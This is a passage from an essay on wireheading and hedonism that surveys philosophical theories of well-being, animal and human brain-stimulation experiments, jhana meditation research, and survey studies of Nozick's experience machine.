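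Heathwood's preferred theory also counts a desire as satisfied if the person merely believes that it is, so it favours the experience machine too. He accepts that deceived people can have a high level of well-being. He thinks readers judge their lives harshly because the lives lack other things, such as dignity, virtue or achievement. Anyone who finds this hard to accept can modify the theory to give more weight to pleasure taken in something true. The modified theory would assign less well-being to someone on the experience machine, but not to the botanist with the electrode, since she is right about what she is feeling.

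The theory also casts doubt on Parfit's example of the addictive drug. Heathwood finds it hard to imagine someone who strongly wants an injection, knows she is having it and still wants it while it happens, yet gets no pleasure from it. The example also conflicts with Parfit's own view that pleasures are experiences people want while they are having them. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, they are like a daily cup of coffee, and it is not strange to say that the user benefits. This argument is persuasive for someone who looks forward to her injection, but less so for someone who feels compelled to take it and likes nothing about it.

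### Attraction and compulsion

Heathwood deals with such a person by distinguishing two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, and their choices show how strongly they want it. In the other sense, they want what genuinely attracts them, which is what appeals to them and stirs some enthusiasm. Someone who spends a sunny afternoon consoling a gloomy acquaintance, when he was attracted to a walk in the country instead, wanted to console the acquaintance only in the behavioural sense. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters for well-being.

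His clearest example comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined being in a state that made him turn on any radio he saw was off. He didn't want to hear music or news and saw nothing good about the radios being on. It is hard to see how turning on each radio could make his life better. Heathwood also describes a smoker who resists cigarettes for a month. Judged by his choices, the smoker got what he most wanted at every moment, yet he would call the month terrible. The attraction theory agrees with him, because the cigarettes attracted him and not smoking didn't.

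If the user of the addictive drug injects herself the way Quinn's man turns on radios, without finding it appealing, she gains nothing, and we can explain this without citing her preferences about her whole life. If the drug genuinely appeals to her, Heathwood thinks she benefits, even if she wishes she weren't hooked.

The theory may seem to exclude too much. Heathwood considers a being that plays chess extremely well and always tries to win, but isn't excited by winning and doesn't mind losing. He concludes that neither winning nor anything else does it any good. This is plausible for a being to which nothing matters, but harder to accept for people, who pursue some of their most important aims out of a calm sense of duty. Suppose the botanist visits an elderly aunt every week because she once promised to, though the visits have never appealed to her. The theory implies that if the electrode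 ends the visits, their loss does not in itself make the botanist worse off. The theory therefore excludes not only compulsions but also some of the desires about the world that seemed to count against wireheading.

Her friendship and her book still count, because they attract her. Whether the current can compete with them depends on what it does to her. If it only compels her to keep pressing a button, she has given up everything that appealed to her and gained nothing. If the sensation itself delights her, she gains a great deal, perhaps more than she has lost. The surgeon can't tell which has happened by counting how often she presses, because a compulsion alone could keep her pressing, as in Quinn's example of someone compelled to turn on radios.

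## Whether stimulation feels best or only compels

Most of the evidence that stimulation feels wonderful comes from counting how often animals press a lever to get it. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, explains that psychologists in the 1950s used "reinforcement" to mean reward, and took reward to mean pleasure. So once Olds and Milner showed that stimulation reinforced behaviour, it seemed to follow that the rats enjoyed it.

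Olds and Milner tested rats in a box with a large lever. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes two consecutive days of testing, with acquisition periods, when pressing the lever delivered current, and extinction periods, when it did nothing. If a rat presses during acquisition and stops during extinction, it is pressing for the current.

A rat might still press only because of a compulsion that takes hold in a small box. Olds raised this possibility himself and tested it with a maze that had a pedal at the far end. Two groups of equally hungry rats ran the maze, one for food and the other for current. On the first run of each day, the rats running for current took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They had not yet received any current on those days, so recent stimulation can't have driven them down the maze. They had learned where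 the current was and went to get it. But a craving can also make an animal learn a maze, so the result doesn't show that the rats enjoyed the current.

Purring was one early sign of pleasure that didn't depend on lever pressing. Norgren writes that in 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs stimulated more than 400 sites in the brains of awake cats, and stimulating three of them made the cats purr. All three were in the posterior lateral hypothalamus, where Olds later found that rats pressed fastest. But cats also purr when they are hurt or frightened, so the purring is only a hint of pleasure.

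Stimulation did not keep its appeal at every site. Some of Olds's rats slowed down when they had the pedal all day. One with an electrode in the septal area went from 1,000 presses an hour to 1,000 in 24 hours. Pearce's early claim that stimulation "never palls" therefore fits the hypothalamus better than the septal area.

### Why some rats starved

Feeding conditions matter a great deal in the popular story of the rat that presses a lever for brain stimulation until it starves. In the best-known experiment, published in 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats food for only one hour a day and offered them brain stimulation during the same hour. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of that hour stimulating themselves that they ate too little to survive.

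In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) gave 16 rats that pressed reliably for stimulation access to water for an even shorter time, only 30 minutes a day. The box had a lever for water on one wall and a lever for current on the opposite wall. Over four days of testing, eight rats almost completely neglected the water. After a rest, Rossi and Stutz repeated the test with food, and the same eight rats neglected that too. The other eight kept drinking and eating as before.

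These rats gave up their only food or water of the day, which is striking but differs from the choice in the story. A rat that can get food for only half an hour a day misses its meal if it spends that time pressing for current, but a rat with food beside it all day can press for an hour and then eat. We also have no reason to think the rats foresaw what would happen if they kept missing meals.

Researchers offered several explanations for the neglect. Spies had earlier suggested that the current mimics the signal that an animal has eaten, so the animal no longer feels hungry. Routtenberg and Lindy thought that changes in temperature, blood sugar and movement might suppress eating. Rossi and Stutz tested such ideas by recording the pattern of stimulation each rat had given itself, then playing it back while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water about as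 much as they did without the current. Stimulation had not removed their hunger or thirst, and Rossi and Stutz concluded that it was the stronger reward, partly because it arrived at once. They could call it stronger only in the sense that the rats chose it over food and water.

Rats don't always choose stimulation over food. In an experiment reported in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (2017), rats choosing between stimulation and sugar pellets either preferred the sugar or had no clear preference. They were kept at about 90 per cent of their normal weight and got their daily food at least an hour and a half after each session. They were hungry, like the rats of Rossi and Stutz, but had much less to lose by missing a few pellets.

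Constant stimulation isn't necessarily fatal either. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015), rats received current for up to six weeks in the medial forebrain bundle, where seven of the eight self-depriving rats had their electrodes. They lost weight at first, stabilised within three weeks and then gained weight while the current continued. The paper presents this as refuting the old belief that the reward from stimulation overrides the need to eat. But the current ran whatever the rats did, so they never had to choose between stimulation and food. The result therefore doesn't show that a rat would stop pressing a lever for stimulation in order to eat.

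### Separating wanting from liking

In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward pathways, produces pleasure. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) that they believed it too. But repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more responsive. If dopamine produced pleasure, addicts should then enjoy each dose more and need less of the drug, and nobody thinks addiction works like this.

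To find out what dopamine does, Berridge needed a measure of enjoyment that didn't depend on what animals try to get, so he used their facial expressions. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015) explains that the experimenter puts the food directly into the rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to approach it or choose to swallow it. This means an animal with no motivation to eat can still show whether it likes the taste.

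By this measure, wanting can fall or rise without a matching change in liking. Destroying rats' dopamine neurons with a toxin, or blocking their dopamine receptors, changes how much they eat voluntarily but seems to leave their facial reactions to tastes intact. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015), raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly towards sweet food, eat more of it and work harder to get it, without reliably increasing their signs of enjoyment.

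*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) describes studies in which drugs that block dopamine, or diets that reduce its release, lowered people's reported desire for more food, cocaine or heroin but didn't change their ratings of the pleasure. Since people's own reports show the same pattern as the rats' faces, it is harder to dismiss those faces as mere reflexes.

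Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) attributes wanting and liking to different parts of the brain. A large and robust dopamine system generates wanting. Liking depends on a much smaller and more fragile network of "hedonic hotspots", small areas of tissue that can amplify the pleasure of sensations such as sweetness. Berridge suggests this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

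It may also help to explain Olds's rats. The electrodes that made rats neglect food lay in the medial forebrain bundle, which carries dopamine fibres, or in the ventral tegmental area, where many of those fibres begin. A current there could easily produce strong wanting, whether or not it also produced liking. This is an inference from anatomy, because a rat's facial reactions show how much it likes a taste, but it has no equivalent expression for liking an electric current.

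Ordinary animals usually like what they want, and the 2025 review treats the dopamine cases as exceptions. A rat that runs towards sugar probably likes sugar. But the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine, and wireheading may well be interference of this kind. So pressing is weakest as evidence of pleasure in wireheading, which is where people have relied on it most.

### Rats that sought out a shock

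If an animal can want something without liking it, it should be possible to make it want something that hurts. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) made rats want a metal rod that gave them a painful shock when they touched it. They put a light-sensitive protein into neurons in the rats' central amygdala, a region that helps give things their motivational importance. They then used a laser to activate those neurons whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

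Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many kicked bedding over it, as rats do to a threat. The stimulated rats kept returning to the rod, and took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, in 20-minute sessions. They hovered over the rod, sniffed it and chewed it, so they sometimes took the shock in the mouth. When Warlow and colleagues put a large block in the way, the rats climbed over it to reach the rod. They even worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks.

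The stimulated rats flinched and pulled away from the shocks just as the controls did, which suggests that the laser did not stop the shocks from hurting. When the laser stayed off, the stimulated rats almost stopped chewing the rod after the first shock, and for the first time they began to bury it.

The rats were not as keen on a harmless rod that triggered the same laser. They should have been if, as a hedonist might suggest, the laser felt so good that it was worth a few shocks. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) tested this suggestion more directly by letting rats earn the laser on its own. About 60 per cent did, and the others made no effort to get it. The table gives the average number of shocks per session for the rats that earned the laser and for those that didn't. In one group the laser activated all types of neurons in the central amygdala, and in the other it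 activated only those with D1 dopamine receptors.

| Neurons activated | Would the rat work for the laser alone? | Laser on, days 1–3 | Laser off, day 4 | Laser on again, day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | yes | 16.9 | 3.0 | 15.9 |
| All types | no | 14.5 | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| D1 only | yes | 17.1 | 2.3 | 15.4 |
| D1 only | no | 13.8 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

Control rats averaged fewer than two shocks a session over the first three days. So rats that didn't seek the laser by itself still kept returning to the rod while the laser was on. The gap on the fifth day suggests that attraction to the laser may have contributed, although the groups were too small to rule out chance. Other laboratories have found the laser more attractive. *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption* (2024) reports that rats licked an empty bottle to get stimulation of the central amygdala, and describes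 the earlier evidence as mixed. Reward from the stimulation itself may be part of the explanation for some animals, but it can't be all of it.

Warlow and colleagues also gave rats a choice between sugar and cocaine. Control rats chose them about equally often. Rats that received the laser with sugar chose sugar over cocaine by about five to one, and rats that received it with cocaine preferred cocaine by the same margin. The preference depended on which reward the experimenters paired with the laser, so the choices alone do not show that the two groups had opposite tastes or that either got more pleasure from the reward it preferred.

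This evidence shows that an animal can learn, overcome obstacles and accept pain to get something that hurts it. Those behaviors were the main reasons for thinking that Olds's rats were in bliss. The evidence doesn't show that his rats disliked the current or felt nothing, since his electrodes were mostly in other parts of the brain.

### What patients felt and did

People can describe what stimulation feels like, and some have found it very pleasant. All of them were patients, since surgeons implant electrodes to treat illness, so their reports may not apply to healthy people.

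The psychiatrist Robert Heath let two patients stimulate several parts of their own brains. He concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients will press at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of the two most often chose a button that made him irritable. When he pressed it, he felt he was about to recall a memory, and he kept pressing to bring the memory into focus. Judging only by the number of presses would have identified the wrong button as the most enjoyable.

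Another of Heath's patients is better evidence that stimulation can feel blissful. According to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), the man, known as B-19, was 24 and had been in hospital repeatedly for suicidal depression. Heath's published account describes him as almost overwhelmed by euphoria when he controlled the current, and he protested when the staff disconnected him. Heath was trying to use the pleasure to make a gay man have sex with a woman, a now notorious attempt at conversion therapy. He had an interest in finding the stimulation powerful, which is a reason to be cautious about his description. Still, B-19 seems to have both liked the current and wanted more of it.

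*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986), which Mind Hacks quotes at length, describes a 48-year-old woman whose desire for brain stimulation became compulsive. Surgeons had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain, and she discovered that it also gave her erotic sensations. She kept the current at 75 per cent of maximum and added short bursts at full strength, which aroused her strongly but never led to orgasm. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and tampered with the device to make it stronger.

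The current also made her ill. At full strength it caused attacks of rapid heartbeat, and during tests it weakened the left side of her body, impaired her verbal abilities and raised her stress hormones. During the last two years the report covers, while she was using the device, she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself and was almost completely inactive. At times she begged others to limit her access, then soon demanded the device back.

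The sensations were pleasant, at least at first, so the current did not merely compel her. But she doesn't sound like someone who had found the best state a human being can be in. On Heathwood's view, how much the stimulation benefited her depends on how much it still genuinely attracted her, and a person who begs others to take it away may have little attraction left. Her case also differs sharply from those of the patients Ng mentions, who stopped after half an hour a day, so neither pattern can be typical of stimulation in general.

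Later patients have mostly had milder experiences. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease, reported in 2005, who switched his device on and off for a "morphine like" sensation he had grown fond of. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by the physicians Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, discusses a man whose doctors stimulated his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He became euphoric as they raised the voltage, but found the strongest setting overwhelming. He later asked for a setting that would make him somewhat happier than his treatment required, and his doctor declined. He asked calmly, didn't tamper with the device, and didn't want the maximum. Of these cases, his is probably the closest to that of a person who enjoyed stimulation and could still think clearly about how much to have.

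Other patients report unwanted effects. *Losing Meaning* (2021) lists alienation, impulsiveness, a loss of vitality and "feeling like a robot" among their complaints after deep brain stimulation, although researchers disagree about how often the treatment causes such changes. Stimulating the thalamus also doesn't usually produce an experience like that of Portenoy's patient. In *Unveiling Functional Architecture of Human Thalamus* (2026), it produced bodily reactions such as palpitations or breathlessness in six patients, and odd mental states such as a blank mind in four. Only one patient had an emotional response, which included laughter. The study linked two nuclei mainly with bodily reactions, and one of them was the nucleus where Portenoy's patient had her electrode.

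Doctors who use stimulation to treat depression aren't necessarily trying to produce pleasure. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) contrasts depressed patients, who can lose motivation even for urgent goals, with the zeal of animals that work for stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle. It repeats a story about macaques that wouldn't let go of the device that triggered the current. The experimenter wasn't strong enough to pull it away, so a mechanic at the air-force base used a motor made for retracting an aeroplane's landing gear. If a gentler current can restore some of this drive to a depressed person, it could help her care about her friends and work again, which would be a good use of wanting and nearly the opposite of what the surgeon is offering the botanist.

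### Meditators who enter bliss at will

Some meditators say they can produce intense pleasure without any device. They practice jhana, a Buddhist form of concentration with eight stages. Joy is strongest in the first three and then gives way to equanimity and more abstract states, such as a sense of infinite space.

Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013), in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, scanned a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of practice. He compared the first stage of meditation to continuous multiple orgasms, and the second to opening a birthday present and finding exactly what he most wanted. He moved his head too much during the first stage to get a usable recording. In the second, activity rose in his nucleus accumbens and in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which other studies have linked with reported pleasure. Areas for movement, vision and hearing became less active,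 so he was probably not exciting himself with small rhythmic movements or happy memories of sights and sounds.

The meditator described the pleasure of jhana as extreme, but activity in his reward system rose only moderately. Hagerty and colleagues suggest that a modest signal may feel intense when the rest of the brain is quiet. If they are right, the strength of a pleasure doesn't depend only on how strongly the reward system responds. A study of one person can't establish this, and nobody has compared jhana with electrode stimulation in the same person.

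Jhana doesn't seem to compel anyone. The man in Hagerty and colleagues' study passed through each stage in about two minutes and moved on when he had planned to. According to the team, meditators report that the states become easier to reach with practice, whereas drug users need ever larger doses, and there are no reports of withdrawal when meditators stop. The team is still cautious, partly because activity in the man's nucleus accumbens fell below its resting level by the fifth stage, which may be a sign of short-term depletion. They add that animals skilled at rewarding themselves would probably have died out, because they would have neglected food and reproduction. Ng argues that there was no evolutionary need for a limit on direct stimulation, but Hagerty's point suggests that evolution may have selected against easy access to bliss from within, which would fit the thousands of hours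 that jhana takes to learn.

A larger study supports some of this and shows that Hagerty's subject is not a unique case. Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025), in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, scanned 20 meditators with an average of about 17 years' practice as they went through all eight stages in about half an hour. The meditators rated qualities such as bliss, contentment and equanimity on a scale from 1 to 10. But Yang and colleagues found reduced local activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, where the earlier study had found an increase in one part. The two studies used different measures and comparison tasks, so their results don't strictly conflict, but the larger one doesn't confirm that jhana works by stimulating the reward system.

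Yang and colleagues also suggest that jhana may counteract craving, because the brain patterns look like the reverse of those in addiction. They didn't measure whether the meditators craved anything less, so this is a hypothesis. *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes jhana as a progressive letting go in which craving falls while experience becomes more positive. This would challenge Heathwood's claim that pleasure consists in wanting a sensation while one has it. He could reply that the meditators are still attracted to the state, even though they don't grasp at it or strive for more.

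These reports are subject to selection bias, since people who found jhana unpleasant, or who couldn't stop once they had started, are unlikely to end up in a laboratory after 17 years of disciplined practice. The training itself might also prevent compulsion, so a device that delivered the same bliss in an afternoon might not be equally safe. Still, if the reports are even roughly accurate, great pleasure doesn't have to cause craving.

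### What a better device would have to do

The devices in these studies are all crude compared with the one the botanist's surgeon describes. In the notation of the earlier argument, *B* is the set of brain states that direct stimulation could produce, and *h* is how good a state feels. Experimenters and doctors have produced only a small part of *B*, which we can call *T*. The evidence suggests that *T* contains some pleasant states, some unpleasant ones and some that animals or people pursue far more than they enjoy. It gives no good reason to think that the best state in *T* feels better than the best moments of ordinary life. But even if every state in *T* felt worse than eating a good meal, the maximum of *h* over the rest of *B* could be much higher.

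Berridge's account of the brain suggests that a method that acted on the hedonic hotspots, and left the dopamine system alone, might produce such a state by increasing liking without much increase in wanting. Pearce's revised plan relies on this possibility. However, the hotspots are small, and Olds estimated that his electrodes activated cells at least half a millimetre from the tip, so a future device would probably have to be more precise than an ordinary electrode. In Berridge's experiments, the hotspots also amplified an existing pleasure, such as the taste of sugar. It is unclear whether they could produce pleasure with nothing to amplify, and the circuit he describes is fragile, so it might not sustain an intense pleasure for a lifetime.

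The meditation research suggests another way to produce pleasure. Yang and colleagues propose that magnetic stimulation or focused ultrasound might one day help people reach states like jhana. If those states are so pleasant partly because the rest of the brain quietens, the most effective device might have little direct effect on the reward system. The experiments on rats that press levers are not evidence against such a device.

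The makers of a device that acted only on liking would also need a better test than the one Olds used. They could deliver the current on a schedule the user doesn't control and ask her how it feels, then separately measure how hard she would work to get it back. High ratings and little effort would suggest that she liked the stimulation without feeling compelled to seek it. Even then, she might come to crave it, because people learn to want what they have enjoyed, and the device would not stop that learning.

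## What people choose when offered pleasure machines

Nobody has built a device that gives people lifelong pleasure, so researchers have to describe one and ask people whether they would use it. Nozick expected most people to refuse his experience machine, and many philosophers took the refusals for granted. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers lists 28 authors who treated the case as a decisive objection to hedonism or similar theories. He then tests how much people's answers depend on how the story is told.

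### Refusals and the reasons people give

In August 2012 Weijers handed out questionnaires in four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven stories. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version of the experience machine, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven used a shorter version in 2018, and 71 per cent of their respondents refused the machine, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

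Weijers also asked people for their reasons, many of which had little to do with the value of reality. About 34 per cent of those who refused rejected some part of the story. They worried, for instance, that the machine would break down, although the story says it works perfectly. Psychologists and philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Another 10 per cent added alarming details of their own, and 9 per cent said it would be depressing to come out every two years, which is a reason a hedonist could share.

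These figures weaken Nozick's case but don't overturn it. Even if the three groups don't overlap and we discard them all, about 31 of the 66 refusals remain, compared with 13 students who accepted. Discarding the 10 per cent may also be unfair. Some of those students said only that the machine seemed scary or unnatural, and according to the encyclopedia, its artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

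Philosophers resist the thought experiment too. Bramble argued in 2016 that computers were too poor at language, gestures and facial expressions to provide the full pleasures of friendship. That was true of computers at the time, but Nozick had asked readers to imagine a machine that could simulate being loved. Christopher Belshaw raised a deeper problem. An ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find it odd, so the machine would have to alter her mind drastically to keep her convinced, and the person enjoying the result might no longer be her. The encyclopedia also counts this as imaginative resistance, because the thought experiment implies that the user survives. But Belshaw questions whether the thought experiment is coherent, and telling readers to assume that it is doesn't answer him.

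In 2018 Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers judge the experience machine thought experiment more reliably than laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the laypeople gave reasons that ignored or embellished the story. For example, one philosopher wrote that his girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople across several versions of the story. They may also have a bias that laypeople lack, since most learned from textbooks that refusing is the right answer.

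In *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, Hewitt proposes describing the circumstances in enough concrete detail that practical worries no longer apply. Telling people to ignore these worries is not enough, because intuitions don't always respond to instructions. She suggests that the machine may seem less repellent when described this way.

### Waking up in the machine

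In 1994 Adam Kolber asked whether people who were already on an experience machine would get off. Felipe De Brigard put this to students in 2010, with 24 in each group. They imagined learning from a reliable source that their lives so far had been simulated, and then chose whether to unplug. Only 3 of the 24 students told that they were really in a maximum-security prison chose to unplug, compared with half of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard told another group only that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine.

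Anyone might prefer a pleasant simulation to prison, whatever else they value, so it is misleading to quote the prison result alone, as is sometimes done, as if only 13 per cent of people would leave a machine for any real life. The Monaco result is more surprising. The artist's life is real and presumably very enjoyable, so it seems better in both respects, yet half the students chose to stay in the machine.

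De Brigard and Weijers attribute this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (2013), Weijers describes students who received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10 per cent swapped their gift for the other when they could do so at no cost. Researchers also offered electricity customers several combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with an expensive but reliable service, 60 per cent preferred what they already had, as did 58 per cent of those with a cheap but unreliable one. Only 6 per cent of each group wanted the other group's service.

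One explanation is that people give a possible gain about half the weight of an equal loss. Suppose the botanist thinks an experience machine would give her 15 units of well-being and take away 10. She would be 5 units better off inside, but if she counts losses double, entering looks 5 units worse than staying out. If she starts inside the machine, the same weighting makes her reluctant to leave.

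However, preferring what one has isn't always irrational. Weijers gives the example of a child's first shoes, which are worth nothing to a buyer but remind the parent of happy times. On his account, keeping them becomes irrational when something else would bring the parent more joy, other things being equal. A hedonist will agree, but a parent may care about these particular shoes and not just the joy they bring. Heathwood's refusal of the billionaire's new life is similar. If attachment to one's own friends and projects is a good reason to keep them, loyalty may explain some of what looks like bias in the Monaco case.

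Basil Smith raised a related objection in 2011. People who leave De Brigard's machine lose everyone they know, even if those people were simulated, and have to start again among strangers. Smith tested a similar story on a more varied group of people in two countries, and his version emphasized that leaving meant beginning a new life. 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59 per cent in De Brigard's survey.

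Weijers later tested the importance of relationships in two online surveys of Americans, reported in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Respondents read a story that offered them a permanent place in a machine that gives far more enjoyable experiences than ordinary life, including time with improved copies of their favourite people. Of 140 respondents, 42 per cent said accepting would be best for them. Another 101 people read a version in which all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and could no longer be reached, and 68 per cent of them said accepting would be best for them.

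A pure hedonist would have accepted both offers, since the machine was far more enjoyable each time. The 26-point rise therefore suggests that many people wanted to keep their real friends, not just the experience of having friends. But if everyone a person trusts has chosen the machine, she may also conclude that it is safe.

In the first survey, people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to accept. Weijers tested many such traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression would make sense, though, because a depressed person has less enjoyment to give up.

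De Brigard still defends the reversed story in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). He adds risk aversion to the possible causes of refusal and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who find their time there meaningful. Risk aversion could explain why someone would refuse a machine she thought would probably be better than her present life, and why she might stay in a familiar simulation instead of trying Monaco.

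### Choosing for Boris

To reduce status quo bias, Weijers wrote a story about a stranger, Boris, who discovers that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He now has to choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and everyone else.

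About 55 per cent of the students chose the machine. Weijers's notes record 77 respondents. A later account gives 82, but 42 out of 77 matches the reported 54.5 per cent, and no whole number out of 82 does.

Weijers's 2018 slides divide the roughly 40-point difference between this result and the one for Nozick's story into three steps. Removing distractions from the story accounts for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality for another 12. Only the last step isolates the effect of the status quo, and the evidence for it is uneven. In a 2011 survey, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger with a divided past, and 45 of 93 chose it for a stranger without one. That difference almost reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the 2012 survey, the difference was so small that chance alone would produce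 one at least as large nearly half the time.

Asking people about a stranger may reduce bias, as Weijers intended, because they aren't defending their own lives. But it may also make them pay less attention to what the stranger would lose. For example, a parent who would never leave her own daughter for a simulated one has no such person to picture in Boris's life.

Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Weijers's story gives Boris a choice between a wonderful life and a much duller one, as well as between simulation and reality. People may think that living in reality is good in itself but that a great deal of pleasure is better. Someone with this view, which Cosker-Rowland calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, can recommend the machine to Boris.

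In Cosker-Rowland's version of the story, Boris has had half of his most enjoyable experiences in reality and half in the machine, and his life will be equally long and happy in either. He will die if he doesn't choose, so neither is the default. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose reality for him. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed, contrary to the story, that the machine was safer or more pleasant.

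The respondents couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a consistent hedonist should think. This is a serious flaw, according to the encyclopedia. Cosker-Rowland replies that people also had to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most wrote that reality matters in itself. Indifferent people should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

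That is a good answer to the worry about missing options, but the survey has another weakness, which some writers call the freebie problem. In this story, Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality. If *p* is the probability that contact with reality is good in itself, and *v* is the amount of good it would add, then choosing reality has an expected benefit of *pv*. A respondent who is 95 per cent sure that hedonism is true still has a small reason to choose reality, because *p* is 0.05. So there could be a 90 per cent majority even if most respondents care very little about reality.

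Weijers and Cosker-Rowland asked different questions, so their results don't conflict. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people answer by calculating what someone would gain and lose, rather than by directly perceiving what is valuable. The calculation can involve two aspects of well-being: how a person is doing and how well her life is going. A machine may improve the first while worsening the second.

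A simple model shows how the same values could produce both results. Suppose each person chooses the machine if its extra pleasure exceeds the value she places on everything it would take away. If those values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 units of pleasure across a hundred people, about 55 of them will choose a machine that adds 5.5 units. Practically all of the same people will choose reality when the machine adds nothing.

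The table orders the surveys by how many people chose the machine. For each survey, it shows which option offered more pleasure and which kept the people or surroundings the chooser already knew.

| Choice | More pleasant option | More familiar option | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boris, with equally happy lives | neither | neither | 10% |
| Nozick's machine, students in 2012 | machine | reality | 16% |
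| Shorter version of Nozick's story, 2018 | machine | reality | 29% |
| Machine in 2062, friends still outside | machine | reality | 42% |
| Already in a machine, Monaco outside | probably reality | machine | 50% |
| Boris, with a happier life in the machine | machine | neither | 55% |
| Machine in 2062, friends already gone | machine | machine, through copies | 68% |
| Already in a machine, prison outside | machine | machine | 87% |

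People chose the machine most often when it offered both more pleasure and a more familiar life, as Stevenson's explanation would predict. But the percentages are only roughly comparable. In three of the surveys the machine was more pleasant and reality more familiar, yet acceptance ranged from 16 to 42 per cent, so the wording and the respondents must also matter a good deal. Stevenson also objects that these surveys forced people to pick one life. Respondents could not answer "don't know", and someone who found the choice almost impossible counts the same as someone who found it obvious.

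### Pleasure and nothing else

All these machines offer a simulated life, whereas the botanist's surgeon offers her only pleasure. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argues that this difference makes the earlier surveys poor tests of hedonism. People on an experience machine can still pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. A mathematician could prove a theorem there and understand the proof as well as she would outside. If she values understanding more than pleasure, and the machine gives her endless time for mathematics, she may have an excellent reason to plug in that has nothing to do with hedonism.

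Even if most people chose an experience machine, that wouldn't show that most people are open to hedonism, because the machine offers more than pleasure. To test that, researchers have to offer pleasure alone. Inglis's Universal Pure Pleasure Machine does this, and she reports that people widely rejected it. She takes this to support Nozick's assumption that most people are not satisfied with hedonism, and his conclusion that the theory is deficient.

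This is the survey evidence that bears most directly on wireheading. It also avoids the freebie problem, because anyone who refuses Inglis's machine gives up an enormous amount of pleasure. In Cosker-Rowland's survey, a slight doubt about hedonism was enough to justify choosing reality, but to justify refusing Inglis's machine, a respondent needs either a strong doubt or a high opinion of goods other than pleasure.

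The refusals don't show which other goods people had in mind. Some may want real friends. Others may think that only experience matters but want more from it than pleasure, so they would turn down Inglis's machine but accept Nozick's.

Even some hedonists could refuse Inglis's machine. Bramble could, because he denies that repeated pleasures add anything in themselves. So could Crisp's reader, who wouldn't give up her novel for any amount of lemonade. Inglis's result is a bigger problem for hedonists who simply add up felt value.

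If everyone is connected to the machine, nobody has to stay behind to look after family or friends, which removes one of the most common reasons people gave for refusing Nozick's machine. But connecting everyone would also end science, art and perhaps the human species, as in Smart's worry about a world of electrode operators. A respondent who is appalled by this may be judging what should happen to humanity rather than what would be good for her. The surgeon's offer to the botanist separates these questions better, although it brings back the botanist's duty to her friend.

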